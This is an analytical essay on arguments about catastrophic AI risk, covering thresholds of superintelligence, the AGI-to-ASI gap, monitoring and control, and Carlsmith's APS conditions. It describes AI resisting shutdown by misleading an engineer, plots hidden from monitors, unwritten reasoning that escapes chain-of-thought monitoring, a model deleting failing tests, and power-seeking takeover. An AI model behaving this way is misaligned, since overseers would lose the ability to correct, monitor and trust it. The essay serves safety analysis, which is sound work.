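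With AI, some small steps may make a large difference. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms, releasing more neutrons. If each neutron leads to 0.99 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to almost none after 1,000 generations, but if it leads to 1.01, they grow to about 21 million. The physics is the same in both cases, and the amount of uranium can differ only slightly.

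A better argument is that gradual progress gives people time to find and fix problems. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this argument against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It bears on whether safety methods would have to work on the first critical try. The argument does not depend on the sorites, since it is compatible with AI eventually becoming dangerous.

Rejecting the sorites argument doesn't show that AI *will* become dangerous, either. The puzzle assumes a series that runs from a clear non-heap to a clear heap, and a farmer with only four grains of wheat can't make a heap. Someone who expects dangerous AI needs separate reasons to think that AI at the top of the scale is dangerous and that developers can build it.

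### An example with five levels

Suppose that AI ability comes in five levels and that systems become dangerous at one of them, meaning that they could cause a catastrophe if they had the wrong goals. Nobody knows which level it is. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Level | Chance that danger begins here | Chance that a system at this level is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
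| 3 | 40% | 70% |
| 4 | 20% | 90% |
| 5 | 10% | 100% |

A level-3 system is dangerous if danger begins at level 1, 2 or 3, so its chance of being dangerous is 10% + 20% + 40% = 70%. Researchers use the same kind of model for ordinary words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates this with a threshold for "tall" that follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 180 cm then has a 50% chance of counting as tall, and a man of 185 cm about 84%.

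"Some AI that developers can build would be dangerous" is true wherever danger begins, as long as developers can reach all five levels. If they could get no further than level 4, there would be a 10% chance that the claim was false. "A level-3 system is dangerous" fails the test, because it is false if danger begins at level 4 or 5. Common claims about AI risk fall into four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | Does it hold wherever danger begins? |
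|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some AI that developers can build would be dangerous | Yes, if they can reach level 5 |
| Direction | A system at a higher level is at least as likely to be dangerous | Yes, if nothing else changes |
| Timing | Developers will build a dangerous system within four years | No |
| Where to stop | It is safe to build systems up to level 2 | No, there is a 30% chance that it is not |

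The claim about direction is weaker than it looks, because abilities do not lie on a single scale. A new model that is much better at mathematics but worse at persuasion might be less dangerous than the old one, even if its average score is higher. People might also improve their defences faster than developers improve AI.

When danger begins depends heavily on the threshold. If developers are at level 1 today and climb one level every two years, danger could begin now or eight years from now. Yudkowsky and Soares say thresholds "don't matter all that much" to their main argument, which requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. But they think thresholds affect how soon people need to react. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and otherwise look much the same, and they grew gradually, yet only humans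 have been to the moon. If AI has a similar threshold, waiting until it is slightly better than people at everything could leave very little time. They also say nobody knows where such a threshold would be. The case for acting early therefore rests on probabilities like those in the table, which are guesses for real systems.

Where to stop is partly a matter of choice. Someone willing to accept a 10% risk could allow level 1 but not level 2, while someone willing to accept 30% could allow both. Many laws draw sharp lines through blurred categories. For example, they treat people as children until they turn 18, although people change little on that day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging such lines by their simplicity, fit with existing usage and fruitfulness, since there is no way to establish that one is the true boundary. Yudkowsky and Soares propose such a line themselves.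 *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's critical review of their book, reports that they would ban owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight. Someone can support that limit without believing that AI becomes dangerous at exactly nine chips.

### Changing the definition halfway through

A vague word does little harm to an argument unless its meaning changes between premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: children should not work, everybody is somebody's child, and so nobody should work. "Child" means a young person in the first premise and a son or daughter of any age in the second.

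When the meaning of "superintelligence" changes during an argument about ASI, the change is usually in how capable the system is. The claim that superintelligence is near refers to a modest system, while the claim that nobody could stop it refers to a godlike one. Both claims could be true, each in its own sense, even if no system is both near and unstoppable.

The five levels illustrate how large the error can be. Suppose the chances that developers reach levels 1 to 5 within ten years are 100%, 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% (these numbers are also invented). Someone who pictures level 2 when judging whether superintelligence is near, and level 5 when judging whether it is dangerous, will multiply 90% by 100% and get 90%. Using level 5 for both judgments gives 10% × 100% = 10%, and using level 3 for both gives 60% × 70% = 42%.

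It is also possible to do the calculation without choosing a definition. For each level, multiply the chance that danger begins there by the chance that developers get that far, and add up the results:

$$(0.1 \times 1) + (0.2 \times 0.9) + (0.4 \times 0.6) + (0.2 \times 0.3) + (0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.59$$

If the two sets of probabilities are independent, there is a 59% chance that developers build a dangerous system within ten years. Calculating this figure does not require deciding which level counts as superintelligence.

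In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses that differ in kind rather than degree. They also try to repair the argument by using one sense throughout. If "intelligence" always means the general, human-like sort, they expect a superintelligence to be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. If it always means skill at reaching a given goal, they point out that programs such as AlphaGo already have superhuman skill of this sort, and ask how such a program would come to consider anything outside its game.

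Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that skill at reaching goals is enough for both premises. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can understand ethics and ask whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. But it will judge the question by its current goal, and changing goals would normally mean fewer paperclips. There are exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy paperclips unless the first AI changes its goal. Häggström concedes that his reply fails if there is an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover and feel compelled to follow. He doubts this but does not rule it out, and concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

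Häggström's repair seems to work logically. AlphaGo is not a counterexample if intelligence means skill at reaching goals across a wide range of environments, because AlphaGo is skilled at only one game. The argument still depends on the claim that developers will build something with much broader skill and be unable to control it, and the repair provides no evidence for that claim.

*Reason* makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, who define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them, so *Reason* argues that including steering in the definition assumes that any intelligent system will reshape the world. The complaint is fair if they then treat "ASI would steer the world" as a discovery. The definition itself is fine as long as they keep it when they argue that ASI is coming, which requires them to show that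 developers will build systems that steer as well as predict.

People can also mistake a possible outcome for a likely one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Bostrom's case that an artificial mind need not care about morality, but objects to using this theoretical possibility to support a much stronger claim about how likely hostile AI is.

### Applying the test to the five steps

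Of the five steps in the risk argument, only the claims that developers will build ASI and that ASI would prevail depend heavily on where superintelligence begins. A proponent needs just one level of ability at which every step holds to conclude that some future AI would probably be catastrophic, even if most people wouldn't call that level superintelligence. But the proponent has to show that the steps hold at every acceptable boundary to conclude that "superintelligence" would be catastrophic, whatever one means by the word.

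Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the need for an exact threshold by arguing that AI will keep improving. If it passes every level that anyone might reasonably name, it will pass the dangerous one too, wherever that is. But this argument depends heavily on continued progress. If AI stalled at about the level of the best human experts, it might stop just short of the dangerous level or just beyond it, and exactly where that level lies would matter a great deal.

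Even a perfect definition of superintelligence would not resolve several other disagreements. A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

### Whether anyone could refute the claim

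Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of rarely defining their concepts precisely and of holding a theory that is unfalsifiable in practice, because it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. They would not expect anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence.

If the claim that some AI would be dangerous has no upper limit, safe systems can't refute it, because a believer can always say that danger begins at a higher level of capability. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, discuss an even broader hypothesis, that virtually any goal "pursued to the extreme" will result in human extinction. No existing system could be a counterexample, because none pursues anything to the extreme. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They ask what a formal model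 would have to include to help evaluate arguments for it, and suggest that the processes involved may be invisible to current scientific methods whether or not the risk is real. If so, confidence in either direction would be hard to justify.

In the five-level example, though, the claim has an upper limit, so a harmless level-5 system would refute it. Running a level-5 system to test the claim could be fatal if the claim is true, so the useful evidence has to come from lower levels.

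Whether such evidence can change someone's mind depends on what they believed beforehand. The original table gives no chance that every level is safe, so if systems at levels 1 to 4 all proved safe, someone who accepted it would conclude that danger must begin at level 5. If they had instead started with a 50% chance that no level is dangerous, and halved all the other numbers, four safe levels would leave two possibilities: danger beginning at level 5, which started at 5%, and no danger at any level, which started at 50%. The chance that no level is dangerous would then rise to about 91%. Both people start out equally uncertain about where the threshold lies if there is one, but only the second can become more confident that no level is dangerous.

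This calculation assumes that a dangerous system at a lower level would have revealed itself. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this. Barnett and colleagues quote them as saying that an AI's friendliness is "just not very much evidence" about what is going on inside it, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody trained the coworker by repeatedly rewarding friendly answers. But Yudkowsky and Soares also cite bad behaviour, such as models cheating on coding tasks, as evidence for their theory. If such behaviour makes the theory more likely, then looking for it and not finding it must make the theory less likely, at least slightly.

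## Whether the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence matters

Looking for bad behaviour in weaker models is useful only if people have time to act on the results and the results still apply to stronger models. Both conditions depend on what happens between human-level AI and superintelligence. If AI went from one to the other in a week, the exact level at which it becomes dangerous would hardly matter, because it would pass every plausible level almost at once. Knowing that level would matter a great deal if the transition took twenty years, because developers might spend years close to it.

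MIRI's *The Problem* says that AI with human-level generality will probably lead to ASI quickly. It cites the record in games and the speed of transistors, and points out that developers can redesign software even after releasing it and can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Evolution could not enlarge the human brain so easily, because a larger brain needs a wider birth canal, which makes walking harder. These are good reasons to doubt that AI would stay at the human level for decades, but they don't show whether it would stay there for three weeks or three years.

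### The dispute over a three-year window

MIRI posted the essay in August 2025 on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. The original version claimed that as soon as AI can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outperforms every human. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that this was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, among other things. One of the essay's defenders agreed that the sentence exaggerated. The current version says only that AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals in board games and in predicting protein structures.

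Critics replied that the correction complicates the whole argument. Suppose that AIs about as good as people at programming, AI research and other desk jobs exist for several years before any AI is wildly superhuman. ASI would then arrive in a very different world:

- It would be obvious to most people that AI was a huge deal, which might prompt governments to act.
- Researchers could have studied when AIs turn against people, and tried out remedies.
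- Human-level AIs could have done a large amount of safety research.
- Developers could use those AIs to guard against stronger ones, or for jobs they would not trust a stronger one to do.

Human-level AIs might have the wrong goals too, but the critics thought people could probably control them. One critic judged that a three-year window makes an AI takeover look about three times less likely, which would lower a 90% estimate to 30%. Another thought there was a 60% chance that AIs would not start plotting against people until somewhat after they outperformed top experts at nearly everything, and about a 35% chance both that this would happen and that people would use the time well enough to hand safety research over to AIs successfully. These figures are personal judgements, but they show how much of the disagreement depends on a period that the essay barely discusses.

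The essay's defenders doubted that anyone could describe the window well enough to rely on it, and one expected the various plans for using it to fail together. Aaron Scher made a similar point, comparing today's safety research to alchemy and its goal to landing on the moon at the first attempt. He thinks it is only "moderately crazy" to expect AI assistance to get researchers from one to the other in about three years, but that anyone who hears of the plan should be very worried.

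Scher was replying to Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's who posts under his first name. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a mostly favourable review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Buck (2025) is fairly sympathetic to the claim that ASI built with current techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. To conclude that ASI *will* kill everyone if anyone builds it, one must also claim either that the world will still look like today's when ASI arrives or that the differences won't matter. Buck thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second claim and barely defend it.

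There is some evidence for the first claim. One reader of the review noted that by 2025 widely available models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, while their economic effects were still fairly small. If abilities keep growing faster than people put them to use, the world could change less over several years than the critics expect, and those years would help only if people did something with them.

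### The first critical try

MIRI has another argument, which does not require AI to improve quickly. It concerns the *first critical try*, the first time safety methods must work on a system that could cause irreversible disaster if they fail:

1. Developers make AI behave well by testing it, finding failures and fixing them.
2. This works only if people survive the failures.
3. Nobody can safely test what an AI does when it has a real chance to take over, because if the test goes badly there may be no way to recover.
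4. Developers therefore have to rely on methods they tested on systems that could not take over.
5. If they go on to build a system that could, those methods have to work without a rehearsal.

Many critics of MIRI accept this. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a LessWrong post, collects several of their replies ("FOOM" is slang for an explosive leap in AI ability). In one, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that developers have to get the first critical try right, but disagrees that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. *The Problem* makes both claims when it says that developers would have "little time to iterate and no prior experience solving the problem on weaker systems". The five steps above don't establish either part, because the time available depends on the size of the gap, and whether there is relevant experience depends on what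 the weaker systems are like.

Other technologies face a milder version of the problem. Car makers crash a few cars and trust the results because the cars they sell are nearly identical. Satellite makers can test parts in a vacuum chamber, but they cannot switch off gravity, and many satellites fail. An AI could be harder to test than either because it might recognise the test. One participant in the LessWrong discussion compared this to a satellite that runs different software in "test mode" and "launch mode" and may only ever be tested in test mode.

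### Dragons

Yudkowsky used a story about dragons to explain why he thinks slow progress does not help. In the story, people raise a dragon in a city. While it is small, its owners can learn how it behaves and correct their mistakes. One day it will be strong enough to defeat the army and burn the city down, and whatever they learned from the young dragon has to hold for the adult one. It makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up. Having a hundred dragons with different owners does not help either, because at some point they become strong enough together to destroy the city.

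The analogy shows that growing slowly does not remove the last untested step. Buck agreed that this step would always carry some risk, but pointed out that Yudkowsky was claiming the methods would *probably* fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia even if nobody has tried it there. To show that the last step is likely to go wrong, one has to name the differences between the safe and dangerous situations and explain why they would make safety methods fail.

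Buck considered two levels of ability, one at which AIs start wanting to overthrow people and one at which they could succeed. The levels need not be close together, since individual humans are clever enough to plot against others but can't overpower humanity. If AIs could overpower people long before they wanted to, people would have very capable helpers that were not working against them. If AIs started plotting long before they could win, researchers would have a good chance of catching clumsy plots and testing remedies. The most dangerous case is that AIs reach both levels at about the same time, because their first serious plot would already be good enough to succeed.

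This seems to be the best reply to the dragon story, but a remedy that stops clumsy plots might teach a stronger AI to hide its plots better. Researchers could also miss the clumsy plots altogether if the steps between systems are too large. A reader of Buck's review gave the example of a developer who runs an AI on 20,000 chips and then on 200,000. If the AI starts to misbehave at 40,000 chips and has learned to hide it by 200,000, the developer never sees the stage when the misbehaviour was visible. Doubling the number of chips each time would give a better chance of seeing it, though the reader doubted anyone could be sure that was cautious enough.

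Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Plots would be harder to detect if the model could do more of that reasoning without writing it down, and this ability has already improved quickly. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as apparently a massive jump in this ability, citing its performance on hard competition mathematics. A monitor that worked well on earlier models could miss more of such a model's reasoning.

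### Would two dozen things change at once?

When Buck pressed him, Yudkowsky imagined two dozen things changing between the situation in which people can observe failures and the one in which failures kill them. People notice twelve of the changes early. Researchers foresee another six and deliberately create them to study them. The last six surprise everyone, and a third of the safety methods fail. Yudkowsky thinks that would be enough to kill everyone. His examples of such changes include AIs becoming smarter than any individual, AIs becoming smarter than humanity as a whole, and each generation of AI writing the next.

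*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and a sceptic, questions the arithmetic behind this kind of argument. If 24 things all have to go right, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance of overall success is

$$0.95^{24} \approx 0.29$$

If the 24 changes are independent, an overall chance of about 90% requires each to have a 99.6% chance of success, which sounds absurdly confident. But they may not be independent. The same calculation would imply that no program could generate attractive pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition all right. Image generators manage this because learning one of these things helps with the others. Similarly, if a single underlying property makes an AI trustworthy, the 24 changes might be closer to one problem than to 24.

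Another commenter asked why it should be fatal if a third of the methods fail. Suppose there are three safety methods, each with a two-thirds chance of working, and they fail independently. If all three have to work, the chance of success is (2/3)³, or about 30%. If one is enough, as when any of three monitors can raise the alarm and have the AI shut down, the chance is 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%. The second figure again depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and it is probably too high, because an AI trying to escape would look for a moment when all three monitors would fail to detect it.

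A reader of the dialogue suggested using the gap to see whether developers prevent problems or notice them only after they occur. Developers who notice each new problem only afterward are likely to be surprised again, however well they fix it. A record of prevention would give more reason to trust them when a mistake could be fatal. Yudkowsky thinks the record is already bad. He pointed to a model that was deleting the software tests it failed instead of correcting its code, while companies went on building stronger models.

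Buck said he would expect methods for stopping such cheating to keep working for one more tenfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) if researchers had worked hard on the problem, found methods that worked well, and then scaled up slowly until AI could more or less replace AI researchers. He added that real companies would probably be far more reckless. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so even under good conditions Buck's confidence covers only about a year of progress at the current pace. Developers would have to repeat this work every year or slow down.

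Kraus (2025), reviewing the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes the same exercise as using each generation of AI to make the next one safer. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, thinks this is the right way to picture the problem. In his view, people would first have to align (give the intended goals to) or control an AI slightly below AGI, then use its help with AGI, and so on, so they would not have to align a strong superintelligence by themselves. Kraus says Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect a sharp break at some point in this sequence.

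A gradual change in a system can produce an abrupt change in the outcome. One commenter gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster. The temperature could vary by small degrees, but a seal either held back the hot gas or did not. The case also supports Buck, because the evidence was available in advance. Earlier flights had come back with damaged seals and engineers had warned against launching in the cold, but the people in charge launched anyway.

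### How quickly AI has passed people at particular tasks

The table gives rough dates for four abilities. In the LessWrong exchange, a defender of *The Problem* supplied most of these dates and conceded that the original sentence was exaggerated.

| Task | Starting point | Far beyond people | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Mid-1960s, programs comparable with human players | Mid-2000s | About 40 years |
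| Go, from playing at all | 2009 | 2017 | About 8 years |
| Go, from the weakest professionals | About 2015 | About 2016 | About 1 year |
| Recognising a dog in a photograph | 2012 | 2017 | About 5 years |
| Mathematics | July 2025, gold-medal score at the olympiad | Not yet in every part of the subject, but AI solved a famous open problem in September 2026 | 14 months to that result |

The two rows for Go describe the same history from different starting points. The gap is narrow if measured from when programs reached professional level, and wide if measured from when they first played sensibly. The choice of starting point is just as open for general AI, because "human-level" can mean the level of a median human or a top expert. AI might take much longer to get from median to expert level than from expert level to something no human can match.

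The defender also argued that what matters is when AI becomes good enough to *use*. The leading program of 2012 could not do a job that required identifying dogs with less than 10% error, but programs that could appeared in 2014 or 2015. They were immediately much faster and cheaper than people and never got tired, so machines became the better choice for the job almost at once. This is a fair point about replacing workers, but it is less relevant to a takeover, where being cheap does not make up for being unable to do an essential part of the task.

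Mathematics is the most recent case. In July 2025, AI was at the level of gifted teenagers: it reached the olympiad gold-medal standard, which dozens of school students meet each year. In September 2026, OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force. Genewein and colleagues also mention AI producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

AI therefore took less than a year and a half to go from the level of a gifted teenager to results that the world's mathematicians had tried and failed to reach. That makes a long pause at the human level look less likely, at least in mathematics.

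These speeds may not apply to general ability, for two reasons. A game has a winner and a computer can check a formal proof, so an AI can practise millions of times and find out each time whether it succeeded. There is no such automatic check for a diplomatic negotiation or a business strategy. People also tend to remember the tasks at which AI quickly surpassed them, and a table of tasks at which it has improved slowly would look different.

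AI's uneven abilities also make the length of the gap hard to predict. If AGI means human level at most tasks, developers reach it only when some of the slower abilities catch up, and the same is true of ASI. The gap's length then depends on how fast those slower abilities go from ordinary to extraordinary, which can't be inferred from the speed of progress in mathematics. But an AI far beyond people at mathematics and programming might help developers fix its weaknesses quickly. Beating experts can also be misleading evidence of an AI's overall ability. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that when AIs beat experts in some contests, they will do so by being massively superhuman in some respects while still being idiots in others.

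### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues examine how AI might get from AGI to ASI, and what might slow it down. They describe four pathways, which could operate at the same time.

**Scaling** means giving AGI more computing power. They estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Each year, chips deliver 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down. The effect on ability is much less certain. If ability grew in proportion to effective compute, it would grow exponentially and the gap would probably be short. If each equal improvement in ability required ten times as much compute, there would be only one such improvement a year.

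Suppose for illustration that diminishing returns of this kind hold and that ASI is five improvements beyond AGI. The gap would be five years at the current rate. If investment stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving, effective compute would rise roughly fourfold a year. Each tenfold increase would take about 20 months, so the gap would be a little over eight years. Developers might also run short of good training data, although Genewein and colleagues think AIs could replace it relatively smoothly by learning from their own experience in simulations and the real world.

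**A change of paradigm**, meaning a new kind of AI, is the pathway whose timing is hardest to predict. It could produce a sudden jump or never happen. Genewein and colleagues note that most past gains in efficiency came from many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This history suggests that gradual progress is more likely, though a sudden jump is still possible.

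Large collectives of AGIs could make the gap very short. If effective compute grew tenfold a year and a company used all the increase to run extra copies, a thousand AGIs would become a million in three years. Whether a million AGIs amount to a superintelligence depends on how well they work together and on whether many ordinary minds can do the work of one extraordinary mind. The cost of running a fixed AI workload may fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But if the most useful AIs keep getting larger, much of that saving will disappear.

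**Recursive improvement** is the feedback loop that Good described, in which AI speeds up AI research. Growth could then be *hyperbolic*, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. For example, if an AI's ability doubled in a year, and each later doubling took half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Real processes reach limits long before that, and their growth curves flatten into an S shape. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows where those limits lie for AI research, because its automation has only just begun. The outcome depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement, and small differences between the two rates are hard to measure early.

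Genewein and colleagues also mention a possible obstacle that more computing power might not remove. Humans take in and communicate information slowly, and on one theory this forces them to form deep, simplified models of the world. Machines can take in vast amounts of data and may never need to form such models, so they might be worse at forming useful new concepts. Training on human writing gives them many human concepts, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

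They think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if one counts collectives, but they also consider it possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. They do not predict how long the gap will be. *My AI Opinions* estimates the time from AGI to an AI that could advance technology by what feels like a century in one year if it controlled resources such as laboratories and factories. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than two years, a 50% chance that it takes less than ten, and a 75% chance that it takes less than fifty. An estimate this wide is hard to act on, but it probably reflects the uncertainty better than a confident prediction of either a week or a generation.

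### Which claims depend on the gap

How long developers take to get from AGI to ASI does not affect the claim that some AI would be dangerous, or the claim that the first system able to take over must already be safe. Buck thinks AIs that are not wildly superhuman pose substantial risk, and that people might hand control to them deliberately or lose it accidentally. If so, a long gap would also mean more years of living with dangerous systems.

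How much warning people will get depends heavily on the gap. If governments waited for AGI before acting and then needed two years to agree on controls, the estimates in *My AI Opinions* imply a 25% chance that the century-in-a-year AI would arrive first. If they needed ten years, the chance would be 50%. The gap also affects how much safety research human-level AIs could do in time. Much of the difference between MIRI's probability of disaster and its critics' lower ones depends on it too.

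The size of an AI's lead over humans also affects what it would do. Buck thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments are much stronger for AIs far beyond human ability than for AIs that are barely superhuman. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI risks little by trying, but one that would probably fail has to weigh what it could gain against the chance that people catch it and shut it down, so it might do better by cooperating. Yet Buck expects that more people would probably die if an AI barely strong enough to take over did so, because it might have to kill them to get their resources even if it would rather not.

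## Defining dangerous systems by their internal capabilities

An AI can weigh the benefits of seizing power against the risk of failure only if it can plan and understands what power would let it do. It can have both abilities without being better than people at everything, which is the main advantage of defining dangerous systems by their properties.

### A separate condition for each danger

An early version is *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, the online encyclopedia that also hosts Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence. The entry uses "advanced" as an informal label for AI that people need to take seriously. The label has no neat set of necessary and sufficient conditions, because an AI could become powerful in several ways. Instead, the entry lists abilities and matches them with the safety problems they could cause.

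Its main example is an off-switch. Suppose an AI is translating a thousand documents when an engineer walks over to switch it off. Two abilities together would lead it to resist:

- *Strategic awareness.* The AI knows that it runs on a computer, that the computer has an off-switch, and that it is less likely to reach its goals once someone has pressed it.
- *Consequentialism across domains.* The AI reasons backwards from goals to actions, even when the steps involve different subjects. To finish the translations it has to keep running, and to keep running it has to stop the engineer, so it might warn that a shutdown would destroy important data.

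An AI that understands what an off-switch does and chooses its actions for their effects could resist shutdown even if it were worse than most adults at mathematics, though it might resist badly. A chess program chooses its moves by reasoning backwards from checkmate, but it knows nothing outside the game. Another system might explain perfectly what an off-switch does, but if it doesn't choose what it writes for its effects, it has no reason to act on that knowledge.

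Arbital compares narrow AI with bees and beavers. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can look at the other's work and think of a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. An AI planning to escape over the internet would have to combine its knowledge of computers, networks and people in this way.

Each condition also sets a deadline for safety research. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* says that researchers need a way to make an AI accept shutdown by the time it understands that people can shut it down. Once the AI can also model its programmers as agents with beliefs and goals, it may look for ways to change those beliefs, so researchers need a way to prevent deception by then. The table gives these two examples and three more.

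| Ability | Problem it could cause | Does the threshold depend on how able people are? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with knowledge of its own off-switch | It resists shutdown | No |
| Modelling its programmers as agents | It hides facts from them | No |
| Finding strategies people did not think of | Nobody can list in advance what it might do | Yes |
| Improving faster than people can react | Several safety methods fail at the same time | Yes |
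| Far outdoing people at persuasion or engineering | It wins a conflict from a weak starting position | Yes |

A general superintelligence would have every ability on the list, so the list is most useful for systems with jagged capabilities. One reader of the entry complained that its author switches between extremely powerful agents and systems that are better than people at only some tasks. Stating each condition separately at least makes these switches easy to notice.

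### Six traits of goal-directed systems

Reasoning from goals to actions comes in degrees. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, defends the claim that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will pursue large-scale goals in conflict with human ones, and that they will gain control of humanity's future. To say what pursuing a goal involves, Ngo proposes six traits:

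1. Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
2. Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
3. Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
4. Scale: its choices take account of effects over large distances and long periods.
5. Coherence: all its parts work towards the plan it judges best.
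6. Flexibility: it adapts the plan as circumstances change.

Each trait is a spectrum, and Ngo doesn't claim that the list is complete. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigation program is slightly consequentialist because it changes the route to avoid traffic. A very good model of physics might have no representation of itself, and a question-answering system might consider only plans for dividing a question into parts.

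Ngo doubts that these traits come automatically with intelligence, since the human visual system does sophisticated work without pursuing goals. He expects AIs to develop the traits only if training selects for them, which it may well do because an AI that plans and adapts is more useful for a broad task. Training on small tasks could also produce large goals. Humans evolved in small groups, yet some now try to influence the whole world for centuries to come.

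The six traits describe how a system pursues a goal, but the danger also depends on what the goal is. A system could score highly on all six and still be harmless, for example if its goal were to remain subordinate to people. Another could score poorly on several and still have power as a goal in itself, because training had rewarded it for gaining power.

### Carlsmith's APS systems

The best-known property-based definition has only three conditions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls a system that meets them an APS system, for "Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware":

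- *Advanced capability.* The system "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world to anyone who does them at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
- *Agentic planning.* It "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world.
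- *Strategic awareness.* The models it plans with "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot" of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

The words "some set" make the first condition much weaker than superintelligence. A system could qualify through hacking and persuasion even if it were bad at chemistry. As a rough test of strategic awareness, Carlsmith suggests asking whether the system could say, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system also has to use that knowledge when it plans.

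AlphaGo counts as an agentic planner but is not strategically aware, because it models only the Go board. Thermostats and forest fires don't count as planners. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't either, unless it writes the plan to promote some objective.

Carlsmith takes care to say what he does not assume. An agentic planner does not have to:

- contain an explicit formula for its objective, or maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities)
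- plan all the time, or have objectives that are simple, long-term or constant
- modify itself or learn after its training
- act directly on the world, since a system that only answers questions can plan its answers
- be a single program.

To illustrate the last point, he imagines a company replacing its chief executive with several systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plans legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the four has the goal of running the company, but together they plan agentically. Checking each component separately could miss an APS system.

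These conditions do not mark the exact point where danger begins. Carlsmith writes that he has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both *necessary* for risk (no system that falls short of it is risky) and *sufficient* (every system that meets it is risky), and he doubts that one exists. He errs on the side of "necessary", so his definition includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. For example, a superhuman hacker with no other talents might qualify and still have no realistic way to disempower humanity.

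Among the more precise thresholds, he prefers the level of automation at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He thinks AI could become threatening before that point, so he does not use it. He also grants that systems outside the APS definition might seek power.

The first condition also depends on the world outside the system, so a definition by internal capabilities still needs some facts about that world. Hacking brings more power in a society that runs on networked computers than in one that keeps its records on paper. Carlsmith notes that the link between skills and power can shift dramatically as technology and society change.

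### From the three conditions to power-seeking

Carlsmith's reason for choosing these conditions is that together they explain why an AI might try to take power from people. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The system has an objective that its designers did not intend.
2. It chooses actions by predicting their results and comparing how well they serve the objective.
3. More power would help it reach the objective. Power here includes money, computing resources, influence, and simply staying switched on.
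4. Its models of the world show this accurately.
5. It therefore tends to choose plans that involve gaining or keeping power.
6. It is better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, so its attempts could succeed on a large scale.

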